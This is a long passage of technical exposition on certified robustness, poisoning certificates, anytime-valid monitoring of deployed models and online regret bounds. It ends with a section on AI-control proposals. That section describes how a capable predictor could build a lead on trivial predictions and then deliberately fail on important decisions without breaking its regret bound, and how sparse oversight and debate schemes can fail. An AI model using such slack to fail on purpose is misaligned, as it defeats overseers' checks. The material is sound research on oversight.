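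Each certificate also applies to only one input. If the inputs vary continuously and the screener uses both labels, some payments lie so close to the boundary between the labels that their certified radius is almost zero. An opponent who can choose the starting payment will look for those payments. Cullen and colleagues say that certified radii can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend sharing the radii only with people who have trusted access to the model.

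The network in a proof can also differ from the one that runs on a computer, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Earlier VNN-COMP contests allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. Two programs could then give opposite answers to the same problem and both be right, one under the original limits and the other under the relaxed ones.

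In 2026 the organisers required the input of every counterexample to satisfy the limits exactly, and recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software rounds too, so the result in very close cases can still depend on the computer. A proof that leaves a margin larger than the possible rounding error avoids this problem, and PyRAT includes rounding in its bounds when it runs on ordinary processors.

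Despite these objections, a narrow certificate is still a proof. It rules out every attack within the set it covers, however skilled the attacker, and testing cannot do this when the set is too large to check exhaustively. Cullen and colleagues accept that such a certificate can improve security. They object mainly to how people describe and use certificates, because they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences.

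Certificates are most convincing when the problem itself determines the set of inputs they cover. The ACAS Xu networks use five numbers describing the positions and movements of two planes to advise aircraft on turns. The properties checked for these networks cover regions of flight conditions, such as every situation where the other plane is far away and much slower. Engineers can define such a region without guessing what an opponent would do.

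### Text and vision-language models

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. The system's owner can instead list the permitted edits. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted versions, there are about 95 trillion possible sentences, which is too many to test individually, but bound propagation can enclose them all in a box. Someone must still judge whether the list omits edits that matter or includes some that change the meaning.

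The safeNLP benchmark builds its boxes from examples. One of its classifiers deals with people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another with medical questions. The designers changed characters and words in each sentence and used a language model to rephrase it. They then used a separate network to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. A proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces, so the 662 that α,β-CROWN found don't show that 662 sentences have paraphrases the classifier gets wrong.

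*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies models that answer questions about images. The method keeps the text fixed, adds noise to the image and generates an answer for each noisy copy. A second model, called the oracle, then labels each answer harmful or harmless, so the smoothing formula applies to the two labels. The certificate covers only changes to the image, and the paper leaves edits to characters and words for future work. The certificate also applies to the majority label, not to the answer a particular user receives. If 60% of the answers are harmless, the majority label has a positive certified radius even though 40% of the answers are harmful.

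The oracle makes mistakes too. Seferis and colleagues prove that the calculated radius remains valid as long as the oracle's error rate is below 50%, but their proof assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. An oracle that overlooks subtle harm would mislabel harmful answers more often, and the calculated radius could then be too large. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle recognises all of these but also passes 30% of the harmful ones. It would label 72% of the answers harmless. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.29, but the true share of 60% supports only 0.13.

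Generating so many answers takes a lot of computation. Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000 copies can be enough, with minimal loss. But in the earlier figures, cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 more than halves the radius when all copies agree.

### Poisoned training data

An opponent may also be able to alter the screener's training data. For example, a gang could use cards it controls to make many small purchases that resemble its planned fraud, so that they enter the training data as genuine. A certificate against such *poisoning* is a proof that changing up to a stated number of training cases would not change the label the screener gives a particular new payment.

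Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a simple way to obtain a guarantee against poisoned training data in 2020. The owner splits the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the contents of each payment. The owner then trains one model on each part and labels new payments by the models' majority vote.

Suppose a million training payments are split into 1,000 parts, and 700 of the 1,000 models classify a new payment as fraudulent. A payment that the gang adds to the training data lands in one part, so it can flip at most one vote. After 199 additions, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, and the label stays the same. Altering an existing payment can affect two parts, because the rule may move the new version to a different part, so the certificate covers only 99 alterations. These limits, about 0.02% and 0.01% of the training data, hold however the gang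 chooses its payments.

Splitting the data into more parts can make the certificate larger, but it leaves each model with less data. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, each of the 1,000 models trains on only about five frauds, which is too few to learn much from. With 100 parts, each model trains on about 50 frauds, but even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 49 additions.

The proof also requires each model to stay exactly the same whenever its own part of the training data is unchanged, so the owner has to fix any randomness in training and avoid choosing settings by looking at all the parts together. The owner also has to trust whoever trains the models, because cryptographers have shown that a malicious trainer can sometimes make a change to a model that no efficient test would detect.

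## Monitoring a deployed model with valid error rates

After deployment, the owner of the payment screener can keep labelling a random sample of payments to check whether the error rate has risen. Suppose the owner tests each week's labels separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. In a year when nothing changes, 52 independent tests raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

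Pooling all the labels collected so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard lower bound that has about a 10% chance of being too high at any one sample size. When they recomputed it after every new case, the chance that it had been too high at some point quickly exceeded 10%. The owner could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, but would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test would be stricter than necessary when the tests share most of their data.

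### Betting against the limit

Suppose the owner wants an alarm if the screener's risk rises above 2%. Imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets on each labelled payment that the risk is above this limit. If the loss on the payment is L, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(L − 0.02)

where the gambler chooses λ, between 0 and 50, before seeing the label. If the chance of an error is at most 2% on every payment, whatever happened earlier, this factor has an expected value of at most 1. No strategy can then make the gambler's expected wealth grow.

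Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of such a gambler ever reaching 1/α euros is at most α. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 euros, the expected final wealth is still at most one euro. A chance above 5% of reaching 20 euros would push that expectation above one euro. An owner who raises the alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the owner checks. Statisticians call this approach *testing by betting*.

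With λ = 1.02, each error doubles the gambler's money and each correct label reduces it by about 2%. A run might go like this:

| Payments labelled | Errors so far | Gambler's money (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 18.8 |
| 101 | 8 | 37.6 |

The alarm goes off at the 101st payment.

This λ is the best choice if the true risk is 4%. The logarithm of the gambler's money then grows by an average of 0.0079 per label and has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 380 labels. If the risk is only 2.5%, the same λ loses money, and even the best λ for that risk needs about 5,100 labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how far the risk has risen. An owner who doesn't know the new risk can divide the first euro among ten values of λ. The total is then at least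 a tenth of what the best of the ten would have earned with the whole euro, so the logarithm has to grow by at most another 2.3.

### Confidence sequences

The owner can also estimate the risk by running a separate bet against every possible value r. After each label, the values whose bets have never reached 1/δ form a range. The bet against the true risk has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, all the ranges contain the true risk. The ranges form a *confidence sequence*, and this guarantee makes it *anytime-valid*.

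The inequality behind Hoeffding's bound supplies one such bet. If the risk is r, the factor e^(λ(L − r) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1 for every λ. Spread the first euro over all values of λ according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ. After t labels, the total is below 1/δ as long as the average loss is within

(1/t) × √((t/4 + ρ) ln((t/4 + ρ)/(ρδ²)))

of r. The owner chooses ρ in advance. Setting it to 304 makes the margin as narrow as possible at 10,000 labels when δ = 0.05:

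| Labelled payments | Hoeffding's margin, for one check at this size | Confidence sequence, for any number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.43 points | 0.51 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.18 points |

Allowing checks at any time adds little to the margin here, partly because Hoeffding's margin is already wide. It adds more for bounds that tighten when errors are rare. For the screener's 100 errors in 10,000 payments, a confidence sequence built from bets spread evenly over all alternative error rates gives about 0.6% to 1.5%, compared with 0.8% to 1.2% for the exact binomial interval.

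### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build a monitor that responds to a shift only if it raises the risk. The owner first calculates an upper bound on the risk before deployment and adds a tolerance to set a threshold. The alarm goes off when an anytime-valid lower bound on the deployment risk exceeds this threshold. For the screener, an upper bound of 1.2% and a tolerance of one percentage point would give a threshold of 2.2%. If each bound has a failure probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

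In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was then tested on blurred, shifted or scribbled-on ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the alarm, although a person would probably find this change the least confusing.

Their method also works when the risk drifts, but it tracks the average risk since deployment, so low risk in the past can hide a recent increase. Suppose the screener's risk is 1% for the first 10,000 labelled payments and then jumps to 4%. The average takes another 5,000 labels to reach 2%, even without allowing for statistical uncertainty. The gambler is also slow to detect the jump, because almost nothing is left of the original euro after 10,000 payments at 1%.

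One solution is to top the gambler's money up to one euro whenever it falls below that. The gambler then keeps receiving new money, so Ville's bound no longer applies. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that if the alarm goes off when the gambler reaches A euros, the chance of a false alarm within m rounds is at most m/A. An owner who labels 10,000 payments a year and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each year would set A to 200,000. Detecting a rise to 4% then takes about 1,500 labels, or eight weeks, no matter when the rise occurs.

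A monitor can also help the owner decide what to change. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate bet for each candidate decision threshold and marks a threshold as unreliable when there is enough evidence that its risk is too high. A bank could then switch to another threshold instead of turning the screener off.

### Saving labels

Labels from a second model can speed up detection if the owner corrects for that model's mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one case with a true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The second model labels all 16. The monitor uses the second model's labels to calculate the average loss on the 15 unlabelled cases. It then adds a correction from the remaining case, equal to the loss under the true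 label minus the loss under the second model's label. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, so the bound on false alarms still holds. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, so the alarm comes sooner.

The gain was modest in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. As noise in a set of images increased, the average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only true labels. A monitor that used no true labels never raised it during the experiment. For a language model answering increasingly difficult questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system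 that is expensive to shut down. A stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

Cao uses unlabelled inputs only to decide when to request labels. When the average input moves away from its usual value, the monitor starts requesting every label, but it raises an alarm only if the labels show that the risk is too high. Inputs can shift without raising the risk. For a model trained to predict incomes in California, the inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in DC.

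Cao tested the monitor on this task and on predicting travel times, with budgets that allowed it to label 0.2% to 1% of cases before any change. After harmful shifts between states, the monitor took 838 to 2,230 cases on average to raise an alarm. The fastest of three methods in which the timing of labeling depended only on earlier labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long.

The monitor did badly when Cao changed the outcomes but not the inputs. On the travel task with the smallest budget, it missed the change in all 500 simulations, each with 200,000 cases. Adding a second channel that requests labels even when the inputs look normal reduced the misses to 49. Harmless shifts also triggered heavy labelling, because the budget doesn't limit labelling after a change. In DC, the monitor requested more than 99.7% of the labels. With A set to one million, as Cao had it, the bound on false alarms over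 a million payments would be 100%.

### Late labels and missing labels

A bank may learn of a missed fraud within days, when a customer complains, but it can be sure that a payment was genuine only after weeks without a complaint. If the owner bet on labels in the order they arrived, errors would come first and could set off a false alarm. The owner should wait until the labels for a whole batch of payments are complete. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee allows such delays, but waiting makes the alarm later. Payments that the screener declined may never get labels, so the monitor can miss a rise in wrongly declined payments.

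Without any new labels, the owner can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. One common method uses old labelled data to find the confidence threshold that the model exceeds as often as it is correct. If the screener was right on 99% of old payments, the owner picks the threshold that its confidence exceeded on 99% of them. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 97% of August's payments, the estimated accuracy for August is 97%.

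Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improved such methods by adjusting the model's confidence separately for each predicted category and averaging several estimates. They tested the improved method on medical images from new hospitals and scanners. For a model that classified skin lesions, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points across seven new datasets, compared with 20.8 points for estimates based on the model's raw confidence.

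The results were much worse for a model that outlined brain lesions in MRI scans. The Dice score measured its performance as the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 100%. The estimated score was off by only 2.1 points on artificially altered scans, but by 25.5 points on real scans from 12 other scanners. One of the simpler methods in the comparison was off by 16.8 points on those real scans, though an owner without labels couldn't have known to prefer it.

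Li and colleagues call reusing the old adjustment on new data "an assumption, not a guarantee". It requires the relation between confidence and correctness to stay roughly the same. If a gang makes half of all small online purchases fraudulent but they look the same as before, the estimated accuracy doesn't change. They recommend labelling a small sample when the shift may be severe, which would also give the owner data for a valid bound.

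### Certifying a model after every update

One alarm can cover a whole series of updates. The gambler bets that the next payment's chance of an error exceeds 2%, whichever version of the screener handles it, so the owner doesn't have to divide α among versions. But a new version may be bad even if no alarm has sounded, since the monitor may not have enough labels yet.

To certify a new version before release, the owner can reverse the bet and wager against the claim that its risk is 2% or more. If the owner certifies version i only when the money reaches 1/δᵢ, the chance of ever issuing a false certificate is at most the sum of the δᵢ. Each version needs fresh labels, because the results of earlier tests may have influenced its design.

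If the owner knows there will be 52 updates, each can have an equal share of a total δ of 5%. For an unlimited number of repeated tests, Podkopaev and Ramdas consider shares of δ/2^i and 6δ/(π²i²), both of which add up to δ. The same shares work for updates. The table shows the approximate number of labels needed to certify the 52nd version if its true risk is 1%:

| Failure probability for version i | Value for version 52 | Labels needed |
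|---|---|---|
| 5% each time, with no useful overall limit | 5% | 960 |
| 5%/52 | 0.1% | 2,200 |
| 6 × 5%/(π²i²) | 0.001% | 3,700 |
| 5%/2^i | About 10⁻¹⁵% | 12,500 |

Even with equal shares, a year of weekly updates would take about 116,000 labels. An owner who can collect only 10,000 would have to update less often or accept a higher limit on the risk.

### Errors before the alarm

Monitoring can limit the chance of a false alarm and the expected delay in detecting a given rise in the error rate, but it doesn't prevent harm done before the alarm. With 10,000 labels a year, the screener handles about 154,000 payments and makes about 6,200 errors during the eight-week delay after its error rate rises to 4%. If labels arrive four weeks late, it makes another 3,100 errors before the alarm. Smaller rises can take much longer to detect. Even with the simple bet that raises the alarm at 20 euros,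 detecting a rise to 2.5% takes about 5,100 labels, compared with about 380 for a rise to 4%. Labelling ten times as many payments would reduce the 6,200 errors to about 700, but it wouldn't reduce the 3,100 errors made while waiting for late labels.

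## Regret bounds for arbitrary sequences of data

After an alarm shows that the screener has got worse, the bank still has to label the next payment. Online learning updates the system after every label. It guarantees only that the learner will do almost as well as the best of a set of alternatives, so the guarantee holds for any sequence of payments, including one that thieves choose.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 fraud rules, each of which labels every payment fraudulent or genuine. One might flag foreign purchases above 500 euros, and another might be last year's screener. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, describe the standard protocol. In each round t, the learner sees an input xₜ, predicts its label ŷₜ, then sees the true label yₜ and suffers a loss. After T rounds, the learner's regret against a comparison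 class F is

Regret = Σ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − min over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ)

The regret bound needs no assumption about where the payments come from. If the outcomes are coin flips, the learner is wrong about half the time, but so is every rule, apart from chance variation, which keeps the regret small.

### Exponential weights

An opponent who can predict a deterministic learner's decisions can make every one of them wrong, so the learner has to randomize. For example, suppose one rule approves every payment, another declines every payment, and the learner follows whichever has made fewer errors so far. The opponent can make the learner wrong on all T payments, while the better of the two rules is wrong on at most half of them, so the regret is at least T/2.

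The *exponential weights* algorithm, also called Hedge, gives each rule the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the rule's total loss so far and η is a small positive number. For each payment, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that rule's label.

The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N for N rules. If the learner picks rule i with probability pᵢ and that rule's loss is ℓᵢ, the update multiplies W by Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ). By the inequality behind Hoeffding's bound, this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m = Σ pᵢℓᵢ is the learner's expected loss on the payment. After T payments, W is therefore at most Ne^(−ηA + η²T/8), where A is the learner's total expected loss. But W is also at least the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηB), where B is that rule's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

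A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln N/2).

With 1,000 rules and one million payments, η is about 0.0074, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 0.7%. The learner's expected number of errors, averaged over its random draws, exceeds the best rule's by at most 1,858. With 95% probability, the actual number of errors exceeds the best rule's by at most about 3,080. The opponent may know the algorithm and see all its earlier choices, but not the random draw for the current payment.

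No algorithm can improve much on this bound in general. If the true labels and the 1,000 rules' labels are all coin tosses, every learner makes 500,000 errors on average, while the best rule makes about 1,620 fewer.

The bound is much better when some rule is rarely wrong. If the bank knows that the best rule will make at most 10,000 errors, it can choose a larger η, which reduces the permitted excess from 1,858 to about 380. If one rule is perfect, the learner can take a majority vote among the rules that have made no errors so far. Each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most nine errors, however many payments arrive.

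### A guarantee relative to the rules

If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 30% of payments, the learner may make 301,858 errors in the year. The bank can reduce this risk by adding better rules. The bound grows only with √(ln N), so using a million rules would raise it from 1,858 to 2,628. If the bank includes its existing screener among the rules, the learner's expected errors will exceed the screener's on the same payments by at most the bound, even if fraud changes completely.

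### Thresholds on a line

The bound is useless for an infinite class of rules, because ln N is infinite. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from i.i.d. data, but an unrestricted opponent requires a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. It is the largest number of errors that an opponent can force on every deterministic learner while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, note that for two labels, a class is learnable online if and only if this number is finite. The best possible regret is then about the square root of the product of T and the Littlestone dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

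The class of rules that flag every payment above some threshold between 0 and 100 euros has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent starts with a payment of 50 euros and declares the learner's label wrong. If the correct label was "genuine", the threshold must be at least 50, so the next payment is 75 euros. If it was "fraudulent", the next payment is 25 euros. The opponent can keep halving the remaining range this way, making the learner wrong on every payment while some threshold still fits all the labels. If the learner randomizes, the opponent can choose each label by tossing a coin. The learner is then wrong half the time on average, while some threshold still fits all the labels.

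This attack needs unlimited precision. If amounts come in whole cents, there are only 10,000 of them, and the opponent can force at most 13 errors this way.

### Opponents who cannot aim precisely

*Smoothed* online learning limits how precisely the opponent can choose inputs. In each round, the opponent chooses a distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. No input may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed *base distribution*, where σ is between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d., and as σ approaches 0 the opponent becomes unrestricted. The labels can still be arbitrary.

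Suppose the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 100 euros and σ = 0.01. The opponent can then confine a payment to a range of one euro but no narrower, so the halving attack stops working after about seven payments.

*Online Learning* proposed studying smoothed opponents in 2011, with thresholds as the motivating example. The difficulty was adaptive opponents, who can choose each distribution based on everything drawn so far. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives a regret bound based on VC dimension, but that bound holds only for opponents who fix their distributions in advance. The paper also explains why the usual proof fails for adaptive opponents.

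In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) solved this by comparing the opponent's inputs with a larger random sample. If we draw somewhat more than 1/σ inputs from the base distribution in each round, then with high probability one of them can serve as the opponent's input for that round. All T of the opponent's inputs are then among independent draws, so an adaptive opponent cannot concentrate them in a tiny region picked in advance. The learner can therefore replace the infinite class with a finite list of rules, chosen so that every rule in the class differs from one on the list only in a tiny region. Running exponential weights on the list gives a regret of about √(Td ln(1/σ)), where d is the VC dimension.

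That algorithm requires knowledge of the base distribution. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gave the first algorithm that works without it for arbitrary labels. Chen and Yu extended the result to predicting numbers with a stronger form of regret, and proved that in this setting the guarantee is unavoidably weaker when the base distribution is unknown. Their algorithm tracks too many hypotheses to be practical.

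Voitovych and colleagues have a faster method. For each new payment, the learner adds random noise to the losses on all earlier payments and picks the rule with the lowest total. The noise stops an opponent from predicting which rule the learner will pick. Finding the rule with the lowest total is an ordinary training problem, but the learner has to solve it for every payment, which means a million times a year.

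The table compares these results for the screener that weighs 20 numbers (d = 21), with a million payments and σ = 0.01. The figures ignore constants and most logarithmic factors, so only their relative sizes mean much:

| Who or what chooses the inputs | Learner | Regret grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, from one distribution | Best known | √(dT) | 4,600 |
| Smoothed opponent | Knows the base distribution | √(dT ln(1/σ)) | 9,800 |
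| Smoothed opponent | Does not know it | √(dT/σ) | 46,000 |
| Smoothed opponent | Does not know it, fast method | d√(T/σ) | 210,000 |
| Unrestricted opponent | Any | T/2 | 500,000 |

Smoothness is plausible for physical measurements, where noise limits anyone's control over the exact input. It is less plausible for card fraud, because a thief can choose a purchase of exactly 49.99 euros and repeat it.

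### When the best rule changes

A learner can have low regret over a year even if it performs very badly for six months. Suppose rule A is right on every payment until the end of June and wrong on every payment afterwards, while rule B does the opposite. Exponential weights soon puts most of its weight on A, and by July B's weight is so small that it takes until about the end of December to catch up. The learner is therefore wrong on nearly every payment in the second half of the year and makes about 500,000 errors. Each of the two rules also makes 500,000 errors over the year, so the learner's regret against them is close to zero.

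Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth addressed this in 1998 by comparing the learner with the best sequence of rules that switches at most S times. Their *fixed-share* algorithm works like exponential weights, but after each payment it takes a small fraction of every rule's weight and spreads it over the others. No rule's weight can then become too small to recover. With the right settings, the regret is at most

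√((T/2) × ((S + 1) ln N + S ln(eT/S)))

for S of at least 1. The second term is the cost of not knowing when the switches will happen. For 1,000 rules and a million payments, the bound grows with the number of switches:

| Best rule may change | Switches in the year | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,858 |
| Monthly | 11 | 10,500 |
| Weekly | 51 | 21,400 |
| Daily | 364 | 53,700 |

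Allowing monthly switches is worthwhile if the best monthly sequence makes at least 8,600 fewer errors than the best single rule.

Other algorithms guarantee low regret on every interval, so the bank doesn't have to guess the number of switches. They start new copies of exponential weights at different times and combine them, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. The weights in a copy that started in July don't depend on A's success in the spring. On any interval of m payments, the regret grows roughly as √m, apart from logarithmic factors.

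Gradual change also increases the regret bound. Suppose each rule's probability of error drifts over the year, and the drifts add up to at most V. The bank restarts exponential weights every m payments and compares the learner with whichever rule is best for each payment. The learner's regret against the best single rule in each block is at most T√(ln N/(2m)) in total. Comparing it with the best rule for each payment instead adds at most 2mV, because the best rule at one point in a block can later trail another rule by no more than the combined change in their error rates. If V is 1, or about two percentage points a week, the bound is smallest with a restart about every 6,000 payments, when it is about 36,000 errors. That is more than three times as many errors as a screener with a constant 1% error rate makes in a year. A tenth of the drift would reduce the bound only to about 17,000, because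 it grows as T^(2/3)V^(1/3).

No useful bound is possible if the best rule can change with every payment. The owner does not have to assume a fixed distribution, but a guarantee against a standard that changes over time requires an assumption about how fast it changes.

### Seeing only part of the results

Exponential weights needs the loss of every rule on every payment, and the learner can compute all of these losses once it has the payment's true label. Sometimes the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. Theorists call this *bandit feedback*, after slot machines, because a gambler who plays one machine does not find out what the others would have paid.

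A bank might have ten ways to verify a suspicious payment, such as a text message or a phone call. It sees whether the chosen method worked, but not whether another would have. The Exp3 algorithm estimates losses by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action and counting the loss of every other action as zero. If it chooses an action 5% of the time, it multiplies that action's loss by 20 on those occasions, so the estimate is right on average. With K actions and T rounds, Exp3's expected regret is at most √(2TK ln K) against an opponent who fixes the losses in advance. For ten methods and a million payments, the bound is about 6,800, compared with 1,070 if the bank could see the result of every method.

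Declined payments may never get labels, so the bank could approve a small random share of them to keep learning, and accept the resulting fraud. If labeling every payment is too expensive, the bank could label a random 1% and update the weights only on those, but the bound for 1,000 rules would rise tenfold, to about 18,600.

The bound is worse when labels arrive late. If each label arrives 19,000 payments late, or about a week, the bank can run 19,000 separate learners in rotation, so that each receives the label for its last payment before its next turn. The bound is then about 256,000 errors. No method can do much better in general, because an opponent who changes tactics every week can exploit the delay.

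### Online guarantees in arguments about AI safety

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Online guarantees and AI control* that theoretical work on AI safety should assume guarantees like these. He wanted to ask whether an AI that predicts well would let us build one that does some other task well, which required a definition of predicting well. He considers a guarantee for i.i.d. data almost impossible to use rigorously, because the inputs a system receives in use rarely follow its training distribution. An online guarantee covers whatever inputs arrive. The comparison class could be every prediction strategy that a living human could carry out.

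This is a good argument for online guarantees, but they hold only while the learner keeps receiving feedback and changing in response, a condition that ordinary deployment often breaks. As Christiano points out in *Handling adversarial errors*, a system that trains for a month and then stops learning has no such guarantee and may repeat the same mistake forever.

He also raises the more troubling objection that a regret bound limits the total number of errors but not when they happen. The 1,858 extra errors in the fraud example could all fall on the 1,858 largest payments. A very capable predictor could do still more damage. If it predicts some trivial detail much better than any human, each success puts it further ahead of the human standard, and it can use up that lead by making completely wrong predictions when the decision is important. If there are more trivial details than important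 decisions, it could get every important decision wrong and still match the best human strategy overall.

Christiano addresses this by adding modified versions of the predictor to the comparison class. One might use the predictor for trivial details and human judgment for important decisions. It would do much better than a predictor that deliberately failed on the important decisions, so low regret against it rules out such failure on a large scale. Christiano calls this approach unsatisfying. It removes the lead that the predictor built up on trivial details, but the regret bound still permits some excess loss, all of which can fall on important decisions.

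If the owner can identify the important decisions in advance, a simpler fix is to use a separate learner for them. With 1,000 rules and 100 important payments, the bound for those payments is about 19 extra errors. This is far below 1,858, but the learner could still get 19 of the 100 wrong.

### When feedback is rare

Rare feedback weakens a limit on the number of errors, because the learner cannot correct an error that nobody reports. If a human checks a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake corresponds to about 100 bad decisions.

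*Handling adversarial errors* has an example with a much larger multiplier. Somebody asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, and then repeats the process on a random half until a single number remains. Suppose the AI is wrong only about whether 1 is prime. Its answers about larger ranges can all be consistent with that error, so each check has only a one in 8,000 chance of finding it. The AI would give about 8,000 wrong answers before receiving the correction.

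Christiano turned this into an open problem in *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*. A predictor answers 100,000 questions a day, and a human has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if the predictor's total loss is at least one bit more than a good reference predictor's. Giving the true answer half as much probability adds one bit of loss. On the questions the human answers, the predictor is guaranteed to lose at most ten bits more than the reference over all time. If the human answers a random question each day, a bad day can add as little as 1/100,000 of a bit to that total on average. The guarantee therefore permits a million bad days, or over 2,700 years.

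Choosing the questions carefully helps. If the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, at least one in 1,000 of which is good, asking the human each day about the question on which the hypotheses disagree most limits the number of bad days to about 1,000. Christiano did not know how to do this for predictors whose hypotheses nobody can inspect, which is a serious gap because they include neural networks.

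*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes asking a human before acting whenever predictors with good records disagree, and otherwise using their shared answer. Suppose a bank has 1,000 fraud rules, one of which is perfect. Each disagreement eliminates at least one rule, so the bank needs at most 999 human answers and never acts on a wrong label. This guarantee is strong, but it requires an explicit list of rules that includes a perfect one. The bank also has to wait for a human whenever the rules disagree, and a bad rule could force that wait at the worst moment.

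Christiano also proposes, in *Synthesizing training data*, training in advance on artificial cases that resemble future ones. One model generates the cases and another tries to tell them from real ones. He calls the scheme "not very good" and offers it mainly as evidence that the problem is not impossible. The generator has to anticipate what will change, so the scheme wouldn't prepare a screener to catch a kind of fraud that nobody has imagined.

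### Letting a second system object

In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano tries to eliminate bad actions altogether. An AI called Alice proposes each action for a robot, and a second AI, Bob, may challenge it. If he does, the two argue before a human judge, and Bob gains a point if he wins and loses one if he loses. Suppose Bob's regret is at most R, and a good strategy would win a challenge against every bad proposal. If Bob gets more than R chances to challenge each proposal, he would miss out on more than R points by letting a bad one through, which the bound on his regret rules out.

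Christiano explains why this works by picturing Bob as a mixture of agents, 5% of which behave sensibly when R is 20. Asking Bob 20 times samples 20 of these agents, which gives only a 64% chance of getting at least one sensible agent. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 samples. Even 20 consultations per action would probably be an unacceptable slowdown, as he says.

The regret can also grow with the number of consultations. If the robot makes N decisions and Bob gets R chances on each, Bob plays RN rounds. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, then R = √(RN), so R = N. The guarantee then allows a dispute over every decision, which would save the human no decisions. Christiano hopes to avoid this when good and bad proposals are clearly different. That is possible in principle, since in the fraud example with one perfect rule, the bound was nine errors for any number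 of payments. But he did not prove that such a bound applies to his scheme, which also requires the human to judge the arguments correctly.

### Low-stakes decisions

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano narrowed the problem to settings where no small number of decisions matters much. He lets ρ be the most value that one decision can lose, and k the number of decisions made before retraining can take account of it. The goal is to lose no more than about ρk√T over T decisions compared with an aligned system, one that acts as its overseers intend. As T grows, this loss becomes small relative to the total value at stake. The standard proof requires a fixed comparison system and a convex loss, meaning that a mixture of two parameter settings never does worse than the average of the two. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for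 them, and says that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

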